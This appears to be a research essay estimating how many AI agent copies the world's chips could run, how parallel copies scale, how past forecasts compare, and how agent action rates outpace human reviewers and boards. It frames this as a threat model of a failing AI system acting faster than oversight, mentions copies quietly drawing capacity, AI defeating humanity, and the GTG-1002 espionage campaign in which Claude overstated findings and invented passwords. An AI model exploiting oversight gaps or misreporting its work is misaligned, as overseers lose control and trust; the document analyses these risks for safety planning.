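To convert throughput into human-equivalents, let $R$ be the tokens produced per second and $n$ the tokens needed for one hour of human work. The number of human-equivalents working around the clock is then

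$$H=\frac{3600\,R}{n}$$

The table uses the range for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Copies, at 35 tokens per second each | Human-equivalents around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 72 million to 720 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 22 million to 216 million |
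| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 1.8 million to 18 million |

Long inputs reduce capacity because they enlarge the cache and because the arithmetic for relating each token to all the others grows with the square of the input's length. An ideal rack's arithmetic circuits are full at 869 users with 8,000 tokens of input, but at only 130 users with 25,000 tokens. Making the input about five times longer, from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens, cuts the world's output by a factor of 12.

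For agents, the middle row is probably the best guide. Epoch AI cites usage data in which the average request has about 6,000 input tokens and the average coding agent's request has about 25,000. Long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand, which would put them below the bottom row. But Epoch AI treated every request as separate, and an agent that reuses its stored input from one step to the next would avoid some of the computation.

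Several other assumptions make the table's estimates too high. The table assumes that all the chips run models rather than train new ones, but OpenAI used less than half of its chips this way in 2025. Kimi K2.6 is also cheaper to run than the best models. Epoch AI rates it close to GPT-5 in capability, so it is reasonable to use GPT-5's token counts. But Epoch AI rates it well behind GPT-5.5, which sells for 7.5 times as much as Kimi. If half of GPT-5.5's price is profit and Kimi sells near cost, as Epoch AI guesses, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run. The middle row would then be about 6 million to 58 million human-equivalents.

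Epoch AI expects the world's capacity for a fixed model and input length to grow 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. If that rate held, all the figures in the table would more than triple by the end of 2026.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from early 2026, uses a much simpler method and gets a far lower count, 6.8 million for the whole world. It allocates 3.6 million chips to running models, assumes that a group of eight produces 1,500 tokens per second on average, and gives each "digital employee" 100 tokens per second. The count is close to Epoch AI's 7 million only by coincidence, since the post counts running copies on all the world's chips, while Epoch AI counted the human work that one company's chips could match. The post's total throughput is about 675 million tokens per second, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, because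 it assumes much less output from each chip.

### What does run

Customers already use most of this capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the newsletter Exponential View that all providers process about 5 billion tokens per second, counting both input and output. If there are eight input tokens for every output token, about 560 million of these are output tokens, equivalent to 2 million to 20 million people working around the clock. The conversion to people is based on software tasks, so it is only rough here, because much of the output is search summaries and chat.

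Demand also appears to be growing about tenfold a year, faster than supply. As spare chips become scarce, a system that ran many extra copies would increasingly have to take capacity from paying customers, and the slower service might alert the operator. This is a weak safeguard, though, since a few thousand copies would hardly affect a large fleet.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is a rare disclosure of a developer's internal AI use. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The count excludes agents on Anthropic's other platforms and those run by its customers.

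Running 30,000 agents at once would take relatively little hardware. If each wrote 50 tokens per second continuously, together they would produce 1.5 million tokens per second. At Epoch AI's rates for Kimi K2.6, about 12 racks could supply that with 25,000 tokens of input per request, or about 144 racks with 128,000. A larger model would need several times as many, but 1,000 racks would be only about 2% of the Blackwell racks that existed at the end of 2025.

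How many of these copies one failing system could command depends on where the failure starts:

- An agent that has stolen a customer's account can spend only what the account allows. At the prices given earlier, 10,000 standard copies of GPT-6 Astra would cost $90,000 an hour.
- A fault that affected every agent on Anthropic's internal platform would involve about 30,000 copies.
- One per cent of OpenAI's estimated output in 2025 would support about 44,000 copies at 50 tokens per second.
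- Reaching millions would require control of the software that assigns work to a developer's whole fleet.

No single developer could reach the world totals in the table. In May 2026, the frontier developers together did not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications.

All copies of a model have the same weights, so a flaw from training could be present in all of them, but that alone would not make them work together. Copies working for different customers have different instructions and access, and most could contribute to the same course of events only if something put them in contact. For a failure that begins in one deployment, it therefore seems more reasonable to assume thousands or tens of thousands of copies than millions.

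### Why copies do not add up like workers

Extra copies help little with steps that depend on one another, and they can interfere with each other. Two copies may duplicate work, especially if they are the same model and tend to try the same ideas. Copies also have to read each other's findings, reconcile changes to the same files and wait for shared equipment, as Sumner's agents did when one slow search froze the disk.

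A common way to express the loss is to raise the number of copies to a power:

$$\text{speed-up}=N^{\lambda}$$

$N$ is the number of copies, and the speed-up is how many times faster they finish than one copy would. The parallel exponent, $\lambda$ (lambda), is 1 if the work divides perfectly and 0 if extra copies add nothing. Economists use the same kind of exponent to describe how research output grows with the number of researchers, who also duplicate each other's work.

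| Copies | Speed-up at λ = 1 | Speed-up at λ = 0.5 | Speed-up at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 63 |

Suppose a course of events requires 1,000 hours of work and one copy works at human speed. Ten thousand copies would finish in 6 minutes at $\lambda=1$, in 10 hours at $\lambda=0.5$ and in 63 hours at $\lambda=0.3$. A crisis team could meet within 63 hours, but hardly anyone could respond within 6 minutes.

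Uncertainty about the number of copies also matters less when the exponent is low. The top of Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI is 750 times the bottom. That range changes the speed-up by a factor of 27 at $\lambda=0.5$, but only 7 at $\lambda=0.3$.

The formula becomes unreliable for very large numbers of copies because $N^{\lambda}$ grows without limit. If 1% of a job has to happen in sequence, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 100, however many copies share the rest. With 10,000 copies, the speed-up is about 99, close to the 100 given by $\lambda=0.5$. With a million copies, $\lambda=0.5$ gives 1,000, but the limit under Amdahl's law is still 100. Any value of $\lambda$ is therefore safe to use only near the number of copies at which it was measured.

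### What is known about the exponent

Some economic models set $\lambda$ to 1. Epoch AI does this in an analysis of an economy run by AI, so doubling the number of copies doubles the output. It lists this assumption among the unrealistic features of its model. The assumption is more defensible for an economy than for a single project, because an economy contains many separate jobs.

The same analysis argues that output could grow more than proportionally with extra chips. A developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies and also train a model that gets more done with the same computing power. If computing power for training and for running copies trade off one for one, which Epoch AI considers plausible but uncertain, doubling both would quadruple output. But training a new model takes far longer than an incident lasting hours or days, so this effect matters for growth over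 years and hardly at all during a single failure.

Evidence from AI research suggests much lower exponents, though it measures something slightly different. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports the findings of an 11-week investigation by METR. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that researchers would have to work about 5 times faster for AI progress to double.

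If progress equals the labour speed-up raised to some power, that power is the logarithm of progress divided by the logarithm of the speed-up. For METR's figures, it is $\ln 1.9/\ln 12\approx 0.26$.

| Basis | Labour speed-up | Progress speed-up | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, staff using the newest internal model | 12 | 1.9 | 0.26 |
| METR, staff using Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier | 6 | 1.9 | 0.36 |
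| Redwood Research, the author's guess | 5 | 2 | 0.43 |
| The AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research reads it | 8 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic's estimate, as Redwood Research reads it | 40 | 2 | 0.19 |

The METR rows are the only ones based on observed progress, but their inputs are rough. The productivity figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The figures also describe the later part of a year in which staff started with weaker models, so the average gain over the year was probably smaller and the true exponent higher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

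The figures in the table describe existing researchers getting faster, whereas the parallel exponent $\lambda$ describes adding workers, who would also have to coordinate. For AI research, $\lambda$ is therefore probably no higher than these figures. Research also has to wait for experiments on a limited supply of chips, but an intruder testing stolen passwords does not, and copies can try different accounts without consulting each other. For that stage of a break-in, $\lambda$ could be close to 1 until the target's servers become the limit.

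Human review also lowers exponents inside companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The exponent could again be higher for agents that skip human review.

The most direct way to measure $\lambda$ would be to give the same problem to different numbers of agents. If nine agents finished in a third of the time one agent took, $\lambda$ would be 0.5. In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar experiment, in which nine parallel agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety research. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings in a common forum. Anthropic's account of AI-driven research, *When AI builds itself* (2026), includes the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 cumulative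 hours, for about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week.

If all nine agents ran the whole time, they took about 89 hours, or less than four days. That is impressive as research, but there was apparently no single-agent run for comparison. One agent might have closed most of the gap in the same time, or it might have got stuck early.

Nobody has reported how fast a single copy would have been on the Bun port, either. Up to 64 copies together worked about 23 times as fast as one engineer. If a single copy would have matched the engineer, $\lambda$ was about 0.75. If it would have been five times as fast as the engineer, the other 63 copies made the job only 4.6 times faster, and $\lambda$ was about 0.37. Both assumptions are reasonable.

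The exponent $\lambda$ also determines whether a fixed budget finishes a job sooner with more copies or with faster ones. An Ultrafast copy of GPT-6 Astra writes six times as fast as a standard copy and costs 36 times as much per hour, so $90,000 an hour buys either 10,000 standard copies or 278 Ultrafast ones. If the whole job speeds up by the same factor as the writing, the two groups finish at the same time when $\lambda$ is 0.5. The Ultrafast copies finish in about half the time at $\lambda=0.3$, and the standard copies finish in a sixth of the time at $\lambda=1$.

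## Forecasts that combine speed and number

Between 2022 and 2025, several writers tried to estimate how many copies of a human-level AI could run at once and how fast each would think. Most started from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it, and that the developer still has the training machines afterwards. Dividing the computation used in training by the computation one copy needs gives the amount of work those machines could do.

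*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, assumes that a human-level system arrives around 2036, takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year each.

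In *What will GPT-2030 look like*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a similar calculation for a model of 2030. He estimated that the computation used to train GPT-3 could instead have generated about 900 billion tokens, which equals 3,400 years of human thinking if people think at 500 tokens a minute. He expected training compute to grow 33,000-fold by 2030. Model size grows with the square root of training compute, so the years of thinking do too, by a factor of about 180. He added another factor of four because GPT-3 was too large for the compute used to train it. This gives 2.5 million years, which he lowered to 1.8 million mainly because developers might run short of training text. His range was 400,000 to 10 million years.

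These are years without sleep or weekends. Counted in working years of 2,000 hours, 1.8 million becomes about 7.9 million.

### Where the 2.4 months comes from

Steinhardt guessed that each copy would work five times as fast as a person, so 1.8 million copies would do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. But on fixed hardware, the fivefold speed doesn't shorten the job, which takes about as much computation as training the model. If the machines took a year to train the model, they would need about a year for the job, whether they ran 1.8 million copies at human speed or 360,000 at five times human speed. Finishing in 2.4 months would require enough hardware to train the model in 2.4 months.

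Steinhardt's faster version has a bigger problem. Under his rule for trading number for speed, a developer replaces $k^3$ copies with one copy that is $k^2$ times as fast, and total output falls by a factor of $k$. With $k=5$, the copies go from 5 to 125 times human speed, and the training budget yields 360,000 years of work instead of 1.8 million. The essay describes this as 360,000 agents each doing a year's work in three days.

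The same rule, however, cuts the 1.8 million copies to 14,400. Each could do a year's work in three days, but together they would need 2.4 months to do all 360,000 years of work. Finishing in three days would take 25 times as many machines. A board that meets monthly would meet at least twice during the 2.4 months, but the three-day version could start and finish between meetings.

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 its own training cluster could run. By his estimates, the cluster did 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and the model needed 10<sup>12</sup> per token. That allows 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies writing 10 tokens per second each. He assumed that each new generation would have ten times the weights and ten times the training data, so training would take 100 times as much computation and running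 only ten times as much. The number of copies would therefore rise tenfold per generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

### The forecasts for 2027

The figure of 100 million human-equivalents comes from *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the 2024 series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He expected tens of millions of GPUs by 2027 and assumed that the best models would cost about the same per token as before. He also assumed that humans think at 100 tokens a minute, a fifth of Steinhardt's figure. Using Steinhardt's figure would reduce the estimate to 20 million.

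Aschenbrenner adds that a developer could go from about 5 to about 100 times human speed by reducing the number of copies to a million. Steinhardt's rule gives a similar result, 800,000 copies at 125 times human speed, but only if the developer starts with 100 million copies at five times human speed, or 500 million human-equivalents. If the developer starts with 100 million human-equivalents, or 20 million copies at five times human speed, the rule gives only 160,000 copies after the speedup.

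Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on models that could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. If a page is 500 words, such a model reads about 60 times as fast as a person and writes 12 times as fast as an advanced typist, but only four times as fast as inner speech. Amodei repeats the range in *The Adolescence of Technology* and warns that the physical world, or the software a model works with, may slow the model down.

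*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In March 2027, the company runs 200,000 copies of an expert programming model, equivalent in the scenario to 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times as fast. Knowt's study notes on the scenario, also titled *AI 2027*, list 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed, then 300,000 at 50 times in September.

The 200,000 copies could amount to 50,000 fast workers in two ways. If each copy already thinks 30 times as fast as a person, four copies do the work of one excellent programmer at that speed, perhaps because they make more mistakes or duplicate each other's work. If the copies are slower, the company has to replace every four with one that runs four times as fast, with no loss in total output. Under Steinhardt's rule, the one replacing four copies would be only about 2.5 times as fast.

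| Forecast | Date | Serial speed (human = 1) | Copies | Target year | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2022 | None given | About 300 million | Around 2036 | Training budget divided by running cost |
| Steinhardt | June 2023 | 5 (range 0.5 to 20) | 1.8 million | 2030 | GPT-3's training budget, scaled up |
| Davidson | 2023 | About 1 | 300,000 of GPT-4, 30 million of GPT-6 | None given | Capacity of the training cluster |
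| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 10 or more, soon after the first systems | 100 million human-equivalents | 2027 | Expected GPU numbers, flat cost per token |
| Amodei | October 2024 | 10 to 100 | Millions | About 2027 | Expected cluster sizes, page-reading and writing speeds |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 30, then 50 | 200,000, then 300,000 | 2027 | Scenario |

### Why the counts differ so much

Most of the disagreement is about how much more a better model costs to run. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that a network of US data centers could support a training run of between 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's budget, in 100 days. If each copy then writes 10 tokens per second, and Davidson's figure for GPT-4 is the starting point, the same machines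 could run:

- 2.3 billion copies if the cost per token stays flat, as Aschenbrenner assumed;
- 23 million if it grows with the square root of the training budget, as Davidson and Steinhardt assumed;
- 230,000 if it grows in proportion to the training budget.

Dividing by the brain's estimated 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second also gives 23 million. The agreement is a coincidence, because the brain estimate doesn't depend on how language models scale. Karnofsky's figure for running compute, a tenth of the brain estimate, would give 230 million.

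The assumption that computation per token stays flat has been the most accurate so far. Davidson's method implied that GPT-5 would need 10 trillion operations per token, but the estimate quoted earlier is 100 billion to 600 billion, less than he assumed for GPT-4. But if a model needs ten times as many tokens as a person for the same task, each count above falls by a factor of ten.

The counts also assume that the developer uses only its training machines. Steinhardt thought that buying more computing power could add another factor of ten, and Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money and rent more hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of AI's cognitive labour at more than twentyfold a year. If that rate continued, a count 100 times too high would be right about 18 months later.

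### The forecasts against 2026

If human thought runs at 8.4 tokens per second, Steinhardt's five times human speed is 42 tokens per second. Standard frontier services reach that in 2026, four years before his target date. A standard copy of GPT-6 Astra writing continuously costs about $9 an hour. Ten times human speed is 84 tokens per second. Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded that in fast mode, producing about 150 tokens per second for $27 an hour. Thirty times human speed is about 250 tokens per second, which is within the advertised maximum of Astra's Ultrafast service, at $324 an hour.

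Fifty times human writing speed is 420 tokens per second. Among frontier services, only GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast tier is that fast, and its maximum of 750 tokens per second is about 90 times human writing speed. Only smaller models have exceeded 100 times human writing speed. The ratios for finished software tasks are much lower.

A service can also become slower after launch. According to a reader's comment on *What will GPT-2030 look like*, a preview version of GPT-4 ran at about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after release but later at 1,200. By Steinhardt's measure, its speed fell from 6 times human speed to 2.4 times.

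Speed has been more expensive than Steinhardt's rule predicts. Six times the speed should cost about 2.4 times as much per token, but OpenAI charges six times as much for Astra's Ultrafast service. Anthropic's fast mode is closer to the rule. It costs twice as much for 2.5 times the speed, and the rule predicts 1.6 times as much. Prices include profit and reflect scarcity, so this is only a rough test.

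The table converts each copy count into throughput to compare it with present capacity. It uses Davidson's and Aschenbrenner's own token rates, and takes human speed as 8.4 tokens per second for the other forecasts. It also assumes that Karnofsky's copies run at human speed and that Amodei's number one million.

| Forecast | Tokens per second per copy | Copies | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
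| Karnofsky | 8.4 | 300 million | 2.5 billion |
| Steinhardt | 42 | 1.8 million | 76 million |
| Davidson, GPT-6 | 10 | 30 million | 300 million |
| Aschenbrenner | 1.7 | 100 million | 170 million |
| Amodei | 84 to 840 | 1 million | 84 million to 840 million |
| *AI 2027*, March 2027 | 250 | 200,000 | 50 million |

OpenAI was producing an estimated 220 million tokens per second in October 2025. That is nearly three times what the copies in Steinhardt's forecast would need, and more than enough for those in Aschenbrenner's. The copies in Karnofsky's would need over ten times OpenAI's output, which is still less than half of what the world's Blackwell chips could generate with inputs typical of coding agents.

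The total for *AI 2027* understates the hardware needed, because a fast token takes more hardware to generate than an ordinary one. If the sixfold price of Astra's Ultrafast service reflects its cost, 50 million fast tokens use the capacity of 300 million ordinary ones, somewhat more than OpenAI's total output in 2025. At Ultrafast list prices, 200,000 copies would cost $65 million an hour, although a developer running its own model would pay less. For September 2026, the scenario had 50,000 agents working at 15 times human speed. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents on its most-used internal platform that August, so the scenario's number of agents was at least the right order of magnitude.

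AI systems are producing many more tokens, but not as many human-equivalents as Aschenbrenner's conversion implies. By his measure of 100 tokens a minute, OpenAI's output in 2025 already matched that of 130 million people. Based on the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks, it matched that of between 800,000 and 8 million people working around the clock.

Steinhardt underestimated how long a model could work alone. He guessed that a 2030 model would run for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree unattended, a task that Epoch AI believes would take an engineer at least two weeks.

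### Research labour and failures

Most of these forecasts are about research or other useful work. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, for example, Cotra and Piper describe a lab that multiplies its workforce 100,000 times and then develops vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes Amodei's description to mean a system that could automate AI research almost completely. A failure may require far less capability and far fewer copies than these forecasts describe.

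Karnofsky describes a catastrophe in which AI systems act together to defeat humanity. His argument depends on how large the AI population could become, but he doesn't estimate how long the defeat would take. Steinhardt comes closer to such an estimate when he discusses hacking. A model can check quickly whether an attack has worked, and many copies can attack different targets in parallel. He expects the need to interact with the target systems to slow the copies only a little.

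The forecasters also expect results to grow more slowly than labour. *Situational Awareness* predicts that a million times more research effort would speed up progress about tenfold, because experiments still need computing power. This implies that progress scales with effort to the power of about 0.17, a lower exponent than METR's figures for Anthropic suggest. In *AI 2027*, according to Knowt, 200,000 fast copies of an AI make overall progress four times faster.

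A more basic objection is that, on the same hardware, capability trades off against speed and number, because a more capable model is usually larger and slower. A forecast that combines the capability of the best model, the speed of a premium service and the number of copies in a fleet running at standard speed describes a system that the hardware could not run.

Aschenbrenner replies that the trade-off keeps improving. Gemini 1.5 Flash, released only a year after the original GPT-4, was about ten times faster and performed similarly on reasoning tests. The gap can be shorter now, at least on some tasks. According to OpenAI, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol overtook GPT-6 Astra on everyday work within two and a half months. This is a good reply for a forecast about 2027 or 2030, since a developer can wait for the cheaper model. But during an incident that lasts a few days, the system would be limited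 to the models and machines already available, and any extra speed would mean running fewer copies.

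## How many actions agents take per hour

An agent affects other systems only through its actions, and it usually has to see the result of one action before choosing the next. On the coding and data tasks that researchers have logged, one agent takes roughly 150 to 430 actions an hour while it is working. A person who needed 15 seconds to check each action could approve 240 an hour.

### What logs count

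In most logs, the closest thing to an action is a tool call, which is an instruction from the model to another program. The match is imperfect because a single call can do anything from reading a file, which changes nothing, to starting a script that changes thousands of files.

Other units give very different counts for the same work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them. By September 2026 it held 229,000 user prompts, 2 million tool calls and 11.6 million logged events, or nearly six events per tool call. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of agent sessions on GitHub, has 28.5 million tool calls and 75.6 million log entries, or fewer than three entries per call. Comparing the two collections by log entries rather than tool calls would misstate their relative activity by a factor of about two.

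Turn counts are an unreliable measure of how many actions an agent takes. An average session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 52.4 tool calls but only 23.7 agent turns, according to *TraceDance* (2026). *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that Codex logs exactly one completed turn per session, however much work it does.

"Request" has at least two meanings. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a task that a user gives the agent in words. The agent works through a request in steps, each consisting of one run of the model and any tool calls it makes, and the average is 10.8 tool calls per request. Elsewhere, a request is a single message from one computer to another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts tool calls because the company cannot reliably link the separate requests from a customer's software into sessions.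 It then groups similar calls into clusters, so each of its examples of risky behavior is a kind of action that may cover many calls.

### The rate for one agent

If an action takes $k$ tokens to write, the model produces $v$ tokens per second and the tool runs for $u$ seconds, the number of actions per hour is

$$a=\frac{3600}{k/v+u}$$

Suppose each action takes 500 tokens and 5 seconds of tool time. At 54 tokens per second, the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, writing takes 9.3 seconds and the agent manages about 250 actions an hour. At 750 tokens per second, writing takes 0.7 seconds and the agent manages about 635. The model is 14 times faster but acts only 2.5 times as often, as Amdahl's law would predict. The gain depends heavily on the tool:

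| Tool time per action | Actions per hour at 54 tokens per second | Actions per hour at 750 tokens per second | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 385 | 4,700 | 12 times |
| 5 seconds | 252 | 635 | 2.5 times |
| 16.8 seconds | 138 | 206 | 1.5 times |

The shortest and longest tool times come from Zhu and colleagues' analysis of logs from 43 developers. The median step spent 0.1 seconds on tools, but the mean was 16.8 seconds because the 4% of calls that lasted over a minute took up 85% of the tool time. The average step also took about 520 tokens, close to the 500 in the example. The agents made 432,510 tool calls in 2,783 hours of work, or about 155 an hour.

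These agents evidently worked in bursts of quick actions with long waits between them. The average rate is the right one for events that unfold over days, but a failure that needed only quick actions, such as deleting files, could happen much faster. At the median times of 4.9 seconds for writing and 0.1 seconds for tools per step, an agent would take about 720 steps an hour.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, timed agents on four scientific tasks and recorded 3.6 to 7.2 steps a minute, or 216 to 432 an hour. Tools took up 54% to 73% of the time. Their results allow a rough test of the formula. The smallest model generated 127 tokens per second and took 7.2 steps a minute, while the largest of the same family generated 70 and took 6.1. The smallest model therefore generated tokens 81% faster but took only 18% more steps a minute. The formula predicts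 about 27% more if both models spend the same time on tools, so it somewhat overestimates the gain here.

Some agents spend much less time waiting for tools. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), agents extracted information from technical datasheets, and tools on the local machine took only 7% to 14% of the time. Making the rest 14 times faster would let these agents act five to seven times as often. This is an upper limit because the rest includes time in a queue, which a faster model would not shorten. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that start-up, which includes preparing the agent and its isolated workspace, took 31% to 48% of the time on coding tasks. Start-up would matter less for an agent that ran for days, because it would normally happen only once.

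### The GTG-1002 campaign

In the best-known claim about the speed of agents in an attack, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the AI made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second. The attackers, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025.

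Anthropic's original announcement gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, which made the attack look about a thousand times faster than it was. Anthropic corrected this the next day, but even the new figure is hard to convert into actions per agent. Two requests a second is 7,200 an hour, which would take about 29 copies at 250 actions an hour each, or fewer if one command could set off many requests. Anthropic does not specify what it counted as a request or how long the peak lasted, and at two per second, a few thousand requests would take well under an hour. Similar caution applies to later incidents, such as the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

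Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. People made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. The report gives times for two stages. In one, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results and approving the next move. In the other, the AI worked for two to six hours and the person worked for 5 to 20 minutes. People contributed about 3% to 5% of the combined time in these stages. They presumably did more when starting each campaign.

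PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that security critics are sceptical of the 80–90% figure. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and pattern of activity, so it is less certain than a count of logged actions. Some of the activity also achieved nothing. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything it claimed.

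### How much people review

By default, users must approve each action Claude Code takes. Anthropic found that newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. As they gain experience, users seem to switch from approving every action to watching and stepping in.

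A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls by agents that customers built themselves. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, probably in part because approving every step is less practical when there are more steps. Anthropic treats these figures as upper estimates because Claude, which it used to classify the calls, sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

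A person can be involved without reading each action. Zhu and colleagues measured the delay around 253,391 Codex tool calls, excluding the tool's running time. This delay would include any wait for approval. For about 90% of the calls, it was under a quarter of a second, too short for anyone to have read the command.

People mostly respond to finished pieces of work. The median wait for a user's next message was 1.4 minutes, including reading, thinking and typing, while an average request kept the agent busy for 4.3 minutes. Someone who always replied in 1.4 minutes could keep about four agents busy. Together, the agents would make around 450 tool calls an hour, but the person would judge only about 40 results. Users often took far longer to reply or left the session open for hours. Including those gaps lowers the average rate from 155 tool calls an hour to about 12.

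Corrections can come late when users wait for an agent to finish its work. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, users objected to the result after about 46% of prompts but interrupted the agent in only about 4% of turns. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. At 155 tool calls an hour, that is enough time for about one call in the median turn and over 140 in the longest turns.

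### Actions and decisions

The ratio of an agent's actions per hour to a committee's decisions per hour means very little, because most actions are minor steps such as reading a file or searching for a word. An agent that takes 250 actions an hour would appear 50 times faster than a committee that settles ten items in a two-hour meeting. Some actions also fail; about one tool call in ten returned an error in the main experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues. Even successful work may go unused, since developers in *SWE-chat* kept only 59% of the code their agents wrote.

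An agent can also finish sooner by taking fewer actions. On the three tasks that required a specialist program, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 14 tool calls and took 244 seconds, while the largest open model in the comparison made 31 calls and took 342 seconds. The open model's results were slightly better, but it took longer to finish despite making more calls per hour, so ranking the two by actions per hour would misidentify the faster agent.

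Each of the committee's decisions also covers many actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each prompt set off about ten actions on average and sometimes over 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. GTG-1002's operators directed thousands of requests with a few decisions. Similarly, a board's vote to withdraw an agent's access would stop all its later actions, if someone could carry out the order.

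Comparing an agent's hourly actions with a reviewer's hourly approvals makes sense only if a person has to approve every step. The comparison then shows how much work would go unreviewed, or how much delay review would cause. At an illustrative 15 seconds per approval, one reviewer could check 240 actions an hour. An agent taking 635 actions an hour would leave 395 of them, or 62%, unchecked.

If the agent has to wait for each approval, the 15 seconds count as extra tool time in the formula. The standard copy slows from about 250 actions an hour to 123, and the fast copy from 635 to 174. The fast copy is only 1.4 times as quick as the standard one because both spend most of their time waiting for the reviewer.

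Approving every step is impractical for a large fleet of agents. At 155 tool calls an hour each, the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform would make about 4.7 million calls an hour, and checking them all would take over 19,000 reviewers working around the clock.

Reviewers could check only irreversible actions. Anthropic classed just 0.8% of its customers' tool calls as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that share held for the 30,000 agents, about 37,000 actions an hour would need approval. That would take around 155 reviewers at 15 seconds per action, or 3,100 at five minutes, a review time within the range for GTG-1002's operators. The scheme depends on recognising irreversible actions before they happen, and Anthropic's figure comes from Claude's own judgments of mostly ordinary work. Irreversible actions would make up a much higher share of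 the tool calls of an agent that was destroying data, and one script could do the damage in a single call.

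## How often boards and cabinets meet and how long they take to decide

The meeting interval of a board or committee is the time between scheduled meetings. Its decision time is the time from when an issue first comes up to when the group commits to act. Either can be much longer than the other. In the 1980s the managers of one computer company held two operations meetings a week and still took a year to decide whether they needed a new strategy. The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee meets about every six weeks, but in March 2020 it cut interest rates two weeks before its next scheduled meeting.

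### Company boards

Spencer Stuart (2025), a firm that recruits directors, found that the boards of large US companies in the S&P 500 index met 7.1 times on average in 2025, or about once every 51 days, down from 8.1 times in 2015. The count includes special and telephone meetings. Individual boards met between 2 and 28 times. About a third met five times or fewer, and 14% met ten times or more.

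Boards of large British companies meet slightly more often. The UK edition of Spencer Stuart (2025) gives an average of 8.2 meetings for the top 150 listed companies, 7.5 of them scheduled. Only 24 companies disclosed any unscheduled meetings, but they averaged 4.5 each, so a company that needs one extra meeting often seems to need several. Other companies may have held unscheduled meetings without disclosing them.

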